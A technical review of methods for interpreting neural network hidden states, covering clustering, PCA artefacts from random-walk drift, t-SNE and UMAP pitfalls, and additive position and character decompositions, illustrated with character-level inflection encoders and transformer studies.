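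Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging the hidden states could produce such a tree even in a network that had learned nothing. The hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words, so their averages are similar even without learning. Elman therefore also clustered all roughly 27,000 individual states, and no occurrence of a word ended up in another word's branch.

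Within the branch for "boy", most sentence-initial occurrences formed one group and most sentence-final ones formed another. Elman explained this grouping by context, though it could be mistaken for a record of position. The sentence-final occurrences resembled each other when similar words preceded them, while the sentence-initial ones shared only the fact that an unrelated sentence came before them. The same mistake is possible with the German verbs, because their last letters all have a word edge on the right and often an e on the left. An encoder that stored only neighbouring letters could still place many of them together.

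A year later, in *Distributed Representations* (1991), Elman turned to principal components. He trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses, then plotted how its state moved as it read each word. The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural, and the fourth separated nouns from verbs. He used the first and eleventh to show how deeply a clause was embedded in others. A plot of only the first two components would have missed much of this, including the distinction between nouns and verbs, which is about as basic to the task as letter identity is to inflection.

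Elman also noticed that his network retained information about earlier clauses when it no longer needed it to predict the next word. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained a similar network on strings from a small artificial grammar, and their cluster analyses showed that its states encoded information about the whole path through the string. According to Elman, they also found that the states distinguished between paths in ways their networks didn't use. These findings make it doubtful that a hard-attention encoder would discard position merely because the decoder can get it elsewhere, though the encoder may store position more weakly.

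When encoder-decoders were introduced in 2014, Cho and colleagues plotted their phrase vectors in two dimensions, with one point per phrase. These plots can show which phrases the network represents similarly, but not how it stores the symbols within each phrase. Aharoni and Goldberg plotted the states for individual characters, which gives more direct evidence of how the network stores them.

Clustering doesn't require a projection. Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, trained an LSTM to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. They grouped the top layer's 512-number states at 50,000 characters into 67 clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. One cluster contained the x of "explains", the v of "everything" and the l of "elderly", different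 letters that each come second in a word starting with e. Another contained mostly the last letters of words.

In this network, context and position sometimes affected the states more than the letter itself did, whereas both inflection encoders grouped their states mainly by letter. The reason may be that a language model has to predict what comes next, and the letter it has just read is only part of the evidence for that. An inflection model copies most letters to the output, so it has to keep them distinct. This fits Aharoni and Goldberg's general idea that what the decoder requires shapes the encoder's states, but the two studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

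*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) uses the geometry of a recurrent network's hidden states to construct a finite-state transducer, a machine that rewrites strings by moving between a fixed set of states. The resulting machines were highly accurate on many datasets for inflection and similar tasks. Running such a machine on new words tests the geometry more strictly than checking whether a plot looks orderly, because the machine can produce wrong outputs.

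### Measurements that would decide

The simplest improvement would be to replace the visual impressions with numbers computed from all 200 coordinates. For the letters, one could divide the typical distance between two states of the same letter by the distance to the nearest state of another letter. For position, one could measure how much of the total variance it accounts for and how accurately a classifier predicts it from each encoder's states. If the classifier did equally well on both encoders, the plots would show a difference in how prominent position is, rather than in whether the encoder stores it. These measurements should use the same balanced sample of characters for both models, cover many of the 100 networks of each type, and include untrained encoders as a baseline.

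Testing whether attention causes the difference requires models that are otherwise alike. Wu and Cotterell trained a suitable set, in which every model learns the alignment during training. The first three models in the table have exactly the same number of parameters, and the fourth has slightly more.

| Model | How the decoder chooses a character | Does it average states? | Accuracy on inflection |
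|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | Scores all characters | Yes | 92.9% |
| Hard attention, free to jump | Scores all characters | No | 93.8% |
| Hard monotonic, simpler version | Scores the current character and those after it | No | 94.4% |
| Hard monotonic, with offsets | Chooses how far to advance | No | 94.4% |

Aharoni and Goldberg's two reasons predict different results for these models. If encoders store position because it helps with scoring, it should be strong in the first two models and weakest in the fourth, whose decoder computes how far to move using only its own state and the current character's. If they store it because it prevents collisions, it should be strong only in the soft-attention encoder. If all four store position equally well, the contrast in the 2017 plots probably came from something else, such as the external alignments, the number of parameters or the 500-word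 training sets.

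## Ways a projection misleads, and how to check

Principal component analysis (PCA) produces smooth curves and gradients even from data that only change gradually. The gradient by position in the 2017 soft-attention plot therefore suggests that the encoder has a direction for position but does not establish it. Checking an orderly plot like this one requires comparing it with a plot of states that drift but have no code for position.

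### Curves from drift

Suppose each letter shifts the state in a direction that depends only on the letter, and the letters are random. Over a long string the state then follows a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the coordinate on component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$, and that component's share of the variance, are

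$$\text{coordinate}_k(t) \propto \cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component falls steadily from the beginning of the string to the end. The second falls and then rises, and each later component adds another half-wave. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola with the steps in order along it. These two components account for 76% of the variance. A second random string would drift in other directions, so the axes from the first string can't be used to find position in the second.

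The curves come from the distances between points. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them. Points close in time are therefore close in space, and the points spread most along an axis on which position changes slowly from start to end. Positions along the second axis must be uncorrelated with those along the first, and the slowest wave that meets this condition goes down and comes back up. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves mostly matched the formula to within the width of the plotted lines.

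A GRU's hidden state is close to a random walk if its update gate stays at a constant value $\alpha$ and its candidate states are random. The only difference is that the GRU also forgets, because it multiplies the old state by $1-\alpha$ at each step. The same analysis shows that the state behaves like a random walk for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, then keeps moving at a roughly constant distance from the origin. The random-walk phase lasts about five letters with a gate of 0.1, which is most of a short word, and about one letter with a gate of 0.5. The problem is therefore worst in encoders that forget slowly.

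Averaging over many words doesn't remove the arch. The average of many random walks is a random walk with shorter steps, and explained variance is a ratio, so the step length cancels out. For nine position averages computed from random strings of nine letters, the first component explains 62% of the variance and the second 16%. A researcher could average thousands of strings, find a clean arch that explains 78% of the variance, and still have no evidence of a position code. Averaging does shrink the arch relative to the spread of states within each position, but a plot of averages doesn't show that spread.

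This artefact probably doesn't explain the 2017 gradient, because those plots pooled individual characters from many words, and random drift would have moved the state in a different direction for each word. But if the state drifts the same way in every word, for instance because it always starts from zero, then it does contain position information, whether or not training put it there.

Random walks are only one source of such waves. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted relative to one another, also produce them. In a commentary on that paper, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that very different datasets can share the same principal components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation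 for shifts. If unit $i$ follows a single signal $z(t)$ with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, its activity is

$$a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t),$$

so one signal spreads over two directions, and the second component looks like the first one's rate of change. In that paper the shifts arise because researchers record brain cells in different sessions. Hidden units are recorded together, but units that respond with slightly different delays would have the same effect, and it would be easy to mistake the extra component for a second stored quantity.

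According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper argues that its own plots, from a network trained on nuclear physics data, are different because the first two components of the network's vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. This is a good argument, since smooth drift would keep neighbouring numbers together. But oscillations that do fit the phantom pattern aren't necessarily phantom, because a genuine code for position can produce the same pattern.

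Standard rules for choosing the number of components do not guard against spurious ones. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) studied economic data that drift but have no common factors. A few components still accounted for nearly all the variation, and both the plot of variances and the usual statistical criteria indicated a small number of real factors.

Shuffling the states across positions before averaging them removes the arch whether drift or a position code caused it, so this test shows only that the states have some order. A better test is to compare the real states with simulated drift. The researcher estimates from the real states how much of the old state survives each step, generates artificial states with the same persistence and random steps, and averages and projects them in the same way. Another good test is to compute the axes from half of the words and project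 the position averages of the other half onto them. Random drift moves the two halves in unrelated directions, so the second curve should be nearly flat. A shared position code produces the same curve in both halves, but so do shared spelling patterns, such as the German ending -en, so the two halves should come from a balanced sample.

### Maps that preserve neighbourhoods

t-SNE starts from the probability that state $i$ would pick state $j$ as its neighbour:

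$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The algorithm then moves points around in the plane until the probabilities computed from their distances there match these as closely as possible. It sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The researcher chooses this number, called the perplexity.

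Cluster sizes mean little because the width is adjustable. Suppose the states for a are spread ten times as widely as those for b, and both groups are far from everything else. The widths for a are then ten times as large, the probabilities come out the same, and the two clusters look equally big in the map. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, because once another cluster is far enough away, its probabilities are practically zero and moving it twice as far changes almost nothing.

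A UMAP projection of a character encoder's hidden states can hide a position axis that all letters share. If each letter forms its own cluster, hardly anything fixes how the clusters are rotated relative to each other, so the shared axis may run left to right within the a's and top to bottom within the e's. A reader might then conclude that the encoder stores position separately for each letter. UMAP also scales distances by the local spacing of the points, so cluster sizes in the map can mislead too. Rerunning the projection with other settings and random seeds exposes some unstable patterns, but any claim about sizes or distances should rest on measurements in the full hidden state.

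PHATE is designed to preserve both local and global structure. It converts the distances between points into the probabilities of a random walk, runs the walk for several steps, and places points close together if walks starting from them end up in similar places. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to recurrent networks. Each point in its map is one hidden unit at one time step in one training epoch, described by the unit's activity across a set of inputs. The map therefore shows how units group together and change during training, but not where the states for a and e lie, which would require a map with one point per character.

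The researchers tested the method on artificial systems with known behaviour and compared it with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and others. On networks trained on brain recordings and on human movement data, summaries of the map agreed with probes and with the effect of removing time steps. However, the method builds in part of the continuity, because it links a unit to itself across time steps and epochs but links different units only within the same step and epoch. A continuous path for one unit is therefore weak evidence on its own. The method also rescales each unit's activity to the same variance at every step and epoch, so a unit that barely responds counts as much as one that responds strongly.

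### Variance and importance

In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, networks gave far more variance to an easy fact than to a hard one. The easy fact's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while the network was learning the hard fact. So if the letter clusters in an encoder move apart during training, the encoder isn't necessarily getting better at distinguishing letters. The hard fact's two values lie close together, and much smaller shifts of the state flipped the network's answers about it than about the easy fact. A rough approximation of the state can therefore damage a low-variance code while leaving the dominant one intact.

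In the closest of these experiments to character encoders, Lampinen and colleagues used 128 datasets to train encoder-decoder transformers to read strings of letters and answer eight questions about them. The simplest questions asked whether part of the string exactly matched a target such as "ABC", and the hardest asked whether the number of matching letters was odd. In the encoder's last layer, none of the eight answers explained much of the variance. Answers that depended on more letters tended to explain more, and more complex answers explained less. In the decoder, answers that came earlier in the output explained more variance. Every answer had the same role in the output, so ranking them by variance would mostly have reflected their complexity, the number of letters they depended on, and their order.

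Similarity scores between networks have the same bias. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by which inputs they represent alike, a network trained on both facts looked much like one trained only on the easy fact and very different from one trained only on the hard fact. Two character encoders could likewise look almost identical because both have strong letter clusters, even if only one stores position. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. The hard fact had slightly more variance than the easy one when networks were trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

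One check is to run the model on the projected states alone and see whether its output stays the same. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that the result depends heavily on the test inputs. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the internal states with SVD and clustering. The simplified models matched the originals better on inputs like the training data than on inputs that required systematic generalisation. Sometimes the simplified model failed where the original generalised, and sometimes it did better than the original, which also makes it a wrong description of the original. For an inflection encoder, the test should therefore include words longer than those in training and unfamiliar letter combinations.

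### Clusters compared with known automata

Many analyses of recurrent networks assume that states in the same cluster mean the same thing. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,350 trained networks in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023). The networks learned to recognise regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, an automaton for strings with an even number of a's needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The researchers ran each string through both the network and the smallest correct automaton, and labelled every hidden state with the automaton's state at the same point in the string. For LSTMs, they used the hidden state and the memory cell together.

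Linear classifiers trained on these labels showed whether flat boundaries can separate the groups. Four clustering algorithms showed whether the groups can be found without the labels. An ambiguity score based on entropy measured how mixed each cluster was. A cluster's entropy is zero if all its hidden states share one automaton state, and one bit if they are split evenly between two.

For regular languages, the assumption held in most cases, especially in well-trained networks. The later version of the study, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), added context-free languages such as nested brackets, which require unlimited memory. The clusters were substantially less accurate for these languages, and the researchers concluded that clustering is not a reliable way to simplify networks for tasks like natural language processing.

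The number of clusters needed to describe an inflection encoder depends on how much information it has to store. A few may be enough if it only has to record whether a word ends in -en. But if the decoder has to spell out the whole word from the final state, each word needs its own cluster, because no two words are interchangeable. The string-repeating GRUs of Csordás and colleagues are an extreme example, since any small set of clusters would merge strings that the network distinguishes.

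A cluster may also combine several positions. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) describes a network in which no flat boundary separated the hidden states for two of the automaton's states, probably because both belong to runs of the letters a to d, and the network used the same region of its state space for such runs wherever they occurred in the string. One automaton state can also be split across several clusters. When Muškardin and colleagues built networks by hand to imitate an automaton, the hidden states formed one cluster for each pair of automaton state and input letter. Two clusters can therefore differ only in the last letter read and be equivalent for everything that follows.

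Longer strings are a useful test here too. Muškardin and colleagues cite work by Zeng and Smyth, who saw clusters become unstable on longer strings. They also cite a study in which rules extracted from a network's clusters classified long strings more accurately than the network did. Such rules, like the simplified models of Friedman and colleagues, may describe the language well but misrepresent the network.

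### Components, samples and colours

Ten components can be paired in 45 ways. Colouring each pair in four ways, for example by letter, position from the left, position from the right and preceding letter, gives 180 possible plots. If each had a one-in-twenty chance of looking orderly by accident, about nine would. A researcher who has looked through these plots should say so, and should test the chosen pattern on words that weren't used to choose it.

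The choice of sample affects a projection's axes as well as the points plotted on them. Every word has a first letter but few have a tenth, so in a natural sample the late positions barely influence the components. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) shows a similar effect with snapshots of networks taken during training. Evenly spaced snapshots gave fairly different curves from ones concentrated early in training. The paper also shows a good way to check a plot. Its curves have a turning point, which random drift can also produce. The researchers treat it as meaningful only because a separate measure of the networks' errors turns at the same time.

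Some projections, such as the linear discriminant analysis Muškardin and colleagues used for their plots, use the labels to choose the axes that best separate the labelled groups. The separation in such a plot is therefore partly a product of the method, which can usually separate even random labels when there are fewer states than coordinates.

The colours may also show the wrong property, such as position from the left when the encoder tracks distance to the end. This kind of mistake delayed the best-documented study of a position code in a language model.

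### A curve that survived the checks

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model is a transformer that reads tokens, and its input does not include the number of characters in the current line. It must track that number and compare it with the usual line width to determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, averaged the model's internal vectors after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150, and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages formed a helix-like curve, ordered by character count.

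By the standards above, this picture proves very little. A random walk of 150 steps would put about 91% of its variance in the first six components and would also give an orderly, wavy curve. The waves have the same mathematical source in both cases. Gurnee and colleagues show with a toy model that waves appear whenever vectors that resemble only their close neighbours are fitted into a few dimensions. We therefore can't tell from the curve's shape whether the model uses it to count.

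Other evidence for the curve came from a dictionary of ten million features, which are patterns of activity that another network had learned without being given the character counts. Ten of these features respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 characters, and these ten alone closely reproduce the curve. This evidence is only partly independent, because the researchers used the counts to pick the ten features.

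The interventions are more convincing. Deleting the main components of the curve affected the model's predictions strongly only where the next token was a line break, while the researchers used random subspaces of equal size as a baseline. They then changed the count itself. In one prompt, the line is 42 characters long, the limit is 50 and the next word is "aluminum", so the model should start a new line. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another:

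$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Whether the model broke the line depended on $c$, even when the swap was limited to the six components. Drift that the model does not use would not have this effect.

They also found the part of the model that uses the curve. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a slight offset, with a similar curve for the line width. Each of these heads responds when the line is almost full, and several with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The explanation also led to a new test using "@@", which marks positions in certain code files and which some of the counting heads also respond to. Inserting it into the prompt diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the line break, whereas most of the 180 two-character strings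 tested had only a moderate effect.

The researchers first tried to find all this with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They didn't know to distinguish the current count from the line width, and they trained probes on quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. Even a good score could have misled them. A weighted sum of the model's activity predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which suggests that the model represents the count along a straight line, when it actually represents it along a curve. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* has since applied the line-wrapping set-up to openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines.

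### Checklist

1. Compute the axes from half of the words and project the other half onto them.
2. Put simulated drift through the same averaging and projection as the real states.
3. Repeat the plot with a balanced sample and with an untrained encoder.
4. Measure distances and cluster sizes in the full hidden state, especially after t-SNE or UMAP.
5. Look for missing information in later components before concluding that the encoder doesn't store it.
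6. Test clusters and simplified states on longer and less familiar strings than those used to find them.
7. Report how many components, samples and colourings were tried.
8. Before claiming that the decoder uses a pattern, change the states along it and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

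## Splitting each state into position, character and remainder

Aitken and colleagues split each hidden state into a position part, a character part and a remainder by averaging the states by step and then by character. They can do this because each state is labelled with how far into the string the encoder was and which character it had just read. Principal component analysis ignores these labels, so one of its axes can mix character and position.

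### Computing the parts

The position part $\mu_t$ is the average state at step $t$, taken over all strings that are long enough to reach it. After subtracting it from each state, we average what is left over all occurrences of a symbol $x$, wherever they stand. This gives the character part $\chi_x$. The remainder $\delta$ is what the two averages miss:

$$\mu_t = \operatorname{mean}(h \text{ at step } t), \qquad \chi_x = \operatorname{mean}(h - \mu \text{ at symbol } x), \qquad h = \mu_t + \chi_x + \delta.$$

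For the r in "hart", the position part is the average state at third letters. The character part is the average difference between states at r and other states at the same positions. The remainder is specific to this r in this word.

With $\bar h$ as the mean of all states and every sum running over all of them, the shares of variance are

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \mu_t - \bar h\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}, \qquad \frac{\sum \lVert \chi_x\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}, \qquad \frac{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

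The three shares add up to 100% and cover all coordinates of the state, so they would give the direct comparison that the 2017 inflection plots lack. Position here is counted from the left. To test for distance from the end, one groups the states by position counted from the right and repeats the calculation.

### Additive and joint codes

The example uses a single unit (one coordinate of the state), two letters and two positions. The second row of the table is the same as the first, except that the two values for B are swapped.

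| Code | A first | A second | B first | B second | Position | Letter | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Joint | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Both units have a mean of 2.5 and a total sum of squares of 5. In the additive unit, the average is 1.5 in first place and 3.5 in second. Each is 1 away from the mean, so over four states position accounts for a sum of squares of 4, or 80% of the total. After subtracting the position part, A averages −0.5 and B averages 0.5, so character accounts for the other 20%. The two parts add up to every value exactly. For example, the value for B in second place is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.

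In the joint unit, moving from first to second place adds 2 for an A and subtracts 2 for a B. These effects cancel, so the average is 2.5 in both places and the position share is zero. The letter averages are the same as before, and the remaining 80% goes into the remainder. Yet the unit has a different value for each of the four combinations of letter and place, so anyone who knows the code can read both from its value. A small position share therefore doesn't show that a state lacks information about position.

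This difference determines whether position can prevent the "collisions" that Aharoni and Goldberg suspected in soft attention. If a decoder averages the two states of a two-letter string, the additive unit gives 2.5 for both AB and BA, but the joint unit gives 1.5 for AB and 3.5 for BA. The collision argument therefore has to be tested on the remainder.

### Dividing the remainder

A large remainder can come from a joint code or from the surrounding letters. To separate them, we average all states of letter $x$ in place $t$, which gives a mean $\mu_{t,x}$ for each combination:

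$$\delta = \underbrace{(\mu_{t,x} - \mu_t - \chi_x)}_{\text{letter and place jointly}} + \underbrace{(h - \mu_{t,x})}_{\text{differences between words}}.$$

Statisticians call the first term an interaction and the whole procedure a two-way analysis of variance. The second term is the difference among states with the same character in the same position, so it reflects the rest of the word.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, measured both terms in small transformers. Each training sequence followed one of three hidden rules, and they split the states by rule and current symbol. In one experiment, each rule was a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. The interaction made up less than 0.1% of the variance between combinations of rule and symbol in the first layer and 51% in the last.

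When Yan and colleagues added the network's own output scores to the regression, the scores accounted for essentially all of the late interaction, which had looked like a change from an additive code to a joint one. The correct prediction depends on rule and symbol jointly, and the last layers were computing it. A strong interaction can therefore reflect an answer the network has already computed rather than a stored pair of facts.

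Interactions are also easy to find by accident. If there were 30 letters in 10 places, with two states for each combination, and the states were pure noise, the letter averages would still account for about 5% of the variance and the interaction for 44%, because 300 averages of two states each can fit a lot of noise. As with projections, the solution is to compute the averages on half of the words and test them on the other half.

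### Unequal letter frequencies

Subtracting position first attributes to position any variance that letter and position share. For example, a unit might store only the letter, with 0 for A and 1 for B. If the sample has three A's and one B in first place, and one A and three B's in second, the unit's average is 0.25 in first place and 0.75 in second. The calculation then assigns 25% of the variance to position, 56% to letter and 19% to the remainder. It therefore reports a position code and a joint code that the unit does not contain.

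If we subtract the letter averages first, the letter gets 100%. That is correct here, but the same order would favour the letter in a unit that stores only position. Giving each combination of letter and position equal weight avoids favouring either, but it requires every combination to occur. In German, for example, ß never begins a word. We can drop such letters, or fit $\mu_t$ and $\chi_x$ together by least squares, which works with some missing combinations but can't estimate their interactions.

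### How a network with attention uses the parts

Aitken and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using artificial tasks. In the simplest, each of three input words has one fixed translation, and the network translates random strings of 15 to 20 words in order. Their recurrent network has soft attention with a simple scoring rule, the dot product of a decoder state and an encoder state:

$$a_{st} = h^D_s \cdot h^E_t = (\mu^D_s + \chi^D_y + \delta^D_s)\cdot(\mu^E_t + \chi^E_x + \delta^E_t).$$

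Here $s$ counts output steps, $t$ counts input steps, and $y$ is the word the decoder has just received. Multiplying out the brackets gives nine terms, so one can calculate how much of each attention score comes from position, from the words, and from combinations of the two.

After training, the position parts of the encoder and decoder states each traced an approximate circle as the string went on, and the two were best aligned when $s = t$. The encoder's remainders were negligible, and the decoder states consisted almost entirely of their position part. The encoder's position and word parts were nearly perpendicular, so the word parts hardly affected the dot product, and only $\mu^D_s \cdot \mu^E_t$ mattered among its nine terms.

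When the network translates the fifth word, the decoder's fifth state points in nearly the same direction as the encoder's fifth position part, so attention mostly returns the encoder's fifth state. That state also contains a word part, which lines up with the output weights for the correct translation, so the network outputs that translation.

The circle lets each decoder step select its own encoder step, because the dot product of vectors of equal length is largest when they point in the most similar directions. If the position parts lay along a straight line through the origin, the highest score would always go to one end of the string. A straight gradient like the one in the 2017 plot would need a more flexible scoring rule, such as the small network that Bahdanau and colleagues used.

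The attention scores are better evidence than the ring of averages, because they show that the network's own calculation depends on these vectors, while drift alone can also produce smooth curves. The researchers also fed the trained encoder empty inputs. Its states followed nearly the same path, differing from the position parts by about 7% on average, so the recurrent updates can track position without input from the words.

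### Reversing, sorting and following commands

When the network had to produce its output in reverse order, it learned the same two curves with one flipped, so the position part of the decoder's first state lined up with that of the encoder's last.

When letters are sorted alphabetically, a letter's place in the input doesn't help predict its place in the output. The position term, which can dominate attention in another task, was negligible here. The largest contribution came from the decoder's remainder combined with the encoder's character part. This makes sense if the remainder records which letter should come next, though the decomposition doesn't show how the decoder determines this.

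Extended SCAN (eSCAN) falls in between. Its inputs are strings of simple commands. For example, "run twice" becomes RUN RUN, "run left" becomes LTURN RUN, and "and" produces no output. Aitken and colleagues trained the recurrent network and a version without recurrence, which receives position vectors as input. Both got at least 98% of the output words right. The position term made up more than 77% of the highest attention scores, and adding the dot products of the decoder's position part with the encoder's word part and remainder raised this to over 87%. These percentages measure the size of the terms, not their effect on the attention weights. The position parts include the overall mean of the states, and the dot product with that mean is the same for every input word, so it cancels when attention converts scores into weights.

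The remainder can contain context from earlier words, as the states at "twice" show. In the recurrent network, these states formed separate clusters for different preceding verbs, and the network represented "run twice" almost like "run run". The network without recurrence produces the same output, but it can't carry the verb forward, so its states at "twice" formed a single cluster. Instead, its word part for "twice" partly opposed the decoder's position part, which lowered the word's own score and shifted attention to the verb before it.

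The split was much less clean for English-to-French translation. In eSCAN, subtracting the position part removed 90% of the variance among the states for a given input word in the recurrent network and 95% in the other network. In translation, it removed only 8% and 25%, and none of the nine attention terms dominated. Inflection probably falls somewhere between the two tasks. Its output mostly follows the order of the input, but whether the a in "hart" becomes ä depends on the word's other letters. Aitken and colleagues didn't test bidirectional encoders.

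### Why the split fails without attention

The same recurrent network without attention also solved the one-to-one task, but its remainders were large, and Aitken and colleagues concluded that the split gives little insight into this network. The decoder receives only the encoder's final state, so each encoder state has to store the earlier words. The states branched like a tree, with a new branch for each possible next word.

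The split has a place for the current symbol but none for earlier ones. Suppose an encoder reads nine random letters and stores them all in the simplest way: each combination of letter and place has its own vector, and the state is the sum of the vectors so far. Let all these vectors contribute the same variance in separate directions. Over the nine steps, the state contains five letters on average. Leaving the position part aside, the variance divides as follows:

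- The character part gets 2%, because a letter has a different vector in each place and averaging over nine of them shrinks the result.
- The interaction of current letter and place gets 18%.
- The earlier letters get 80%.

The code is a plain sum, but an analyst who computed only the three basic parts would find a remainder of 98% and might conclude that the code is very complicated. An analyst can avoid this mistake by giving each place its own set of letter averages and applying all the sets to the final state. This leads to the filler-role formulas that McCoy and colleagues tested.

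Labels that contain enough information for the task can still leave a large remainder. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on balanced bracket strings scattered among random symbols. Predicting the next bracket requires knowing only how many brackets are still open and how many are still to come. But the network had kept the whole history: grouping its states by the number of open brackets failed to explain 58–84% of their variance, while grouping them by the entire bracket sequence so far left only about 3% unexplained.

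### Demixed principal component analysis

The averages $\mu_t$ and $\chi_x$ still have as many coordinates as the state. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) describe a way to find a few axes for each part. They developed it for recordings of brain cells, but it works the same way with hidden units. For each part $\phi$, such as position, it minimizes

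$$L_\phi = \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2,$$

where $X$ contains the centred states as columns, and $X_\phi$ contains the corresponding averages. $D_\phi$ reads a few numbers from the full state, and $F_\phi$ uses them to rebuild the average. The solution takes a least-squares regression followed by an SVD.

Ordinary principal components use the same axis to read a value from the state and to rebuild part of the state from that value. Separate axes help when the directions for position and letter are not perpendicular. Suppose the state is $p\,(1,0) + q\,(1,1)$, where $p$ represents position and $q$ the letter. Reading along $(1,0)$ gives $p + q$, a mixture. Reading with the weights $(1,-1)$ gives $p$ alone, and multiplying it by $(1,0)$ rebuilds the position part. In four datasets from monkeys and rats, Kobak and colleagues captured almost as much variance with separate axes as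 with ordinary principal components, while also separating the experimental variables. Most axes for different variables were nearly perpendicular, but 38 of 277 pairs clearly were not.

Between 65% and 90% of the non-noise variance followed the time course of a trial, regardless of what the animal saw or decided. This corresponds to the position part, and a standard analysis of only stimuli and decisions would have left it out.

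The method needs one change before it is applied to a character encoder. Kobak and colleagues group the interaction of stimulus and time with the stimulus part, because they expect every response to change over time. If letters are treated as stimuli and positions as times, this grouping would count a joint code for letter and position as letter information, so the interaction needs its own term. The method also requires data for every combination of labels, and it fails if the strongest directions for two variables coincide. In their experience, separating the variables well took about 100 neurons, and each direction of Aharoni and Goldberg's bidirectional encoders has about that many units.

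An apparent interaction between two variables can also be the effect of a third variable that they determine. In one of their datasets, monkeys saw two stimuli in turn, either in the same location or in opposite ones, and had to report whether the locations matched. The analysis found strong interactions between the first stimulus and the decision, but these reflected the location of the second stimulus, which can be worked out from the first stimulus and the decision. Similarly, a unit that responds to the last letter of a word would appear to combine position from the left with word length.

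Neuroscientists still use the method. For example, *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* divides the variance into parts due to task, target location and their interaction.

### Position and context in transformers

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the states of pretrained language models in a similar way:

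$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

The position part is the same as before, apart from the overall mean $\mu$, but the "context" part is the average over a whole sequence $c$. For "hart", it would be the average of all four states, which can reflect the word's length but not which letter the encoder has just read. Information about the current token goes into the remainder, which Song and Zhong found was not negligible. Remainders from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

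In GPT-2, the position parts formed a smooth spiral, mostly within about a dozen dimensions, and were nearly perpendicular to the context parts. On the same web text, the position part averaged 0.84 times the size of the centred states in GPT-2 and 0.14 times in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its input, whereas Llama 2 applies position only when it computes attention.

Position parts don't always form smooth curves either. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers written as single characters, and its position parts changed abruptly from one place to the next. The ten lowest frequencies explained about half of the pattern of similarities between these parts, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. A search for smooth curves, such as gradients or spirals, would therefore miss some position codes that models learn on character-level tasks.

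Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, built the separation into a transformer encoder by reserving 48 numbers per token for position and 720 for meaning. Two components captured 94% of the variance of its learned position vectors, compared with 23% in an ordinary encoder that adds position to the token vectors. In later layers, the position numbers increasingly grouped tokens by sentence. This grouping disappeared when Lequeu and colleagues stopped position and meaning from mixing in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so the network needed both to identify where sentences begin and end.

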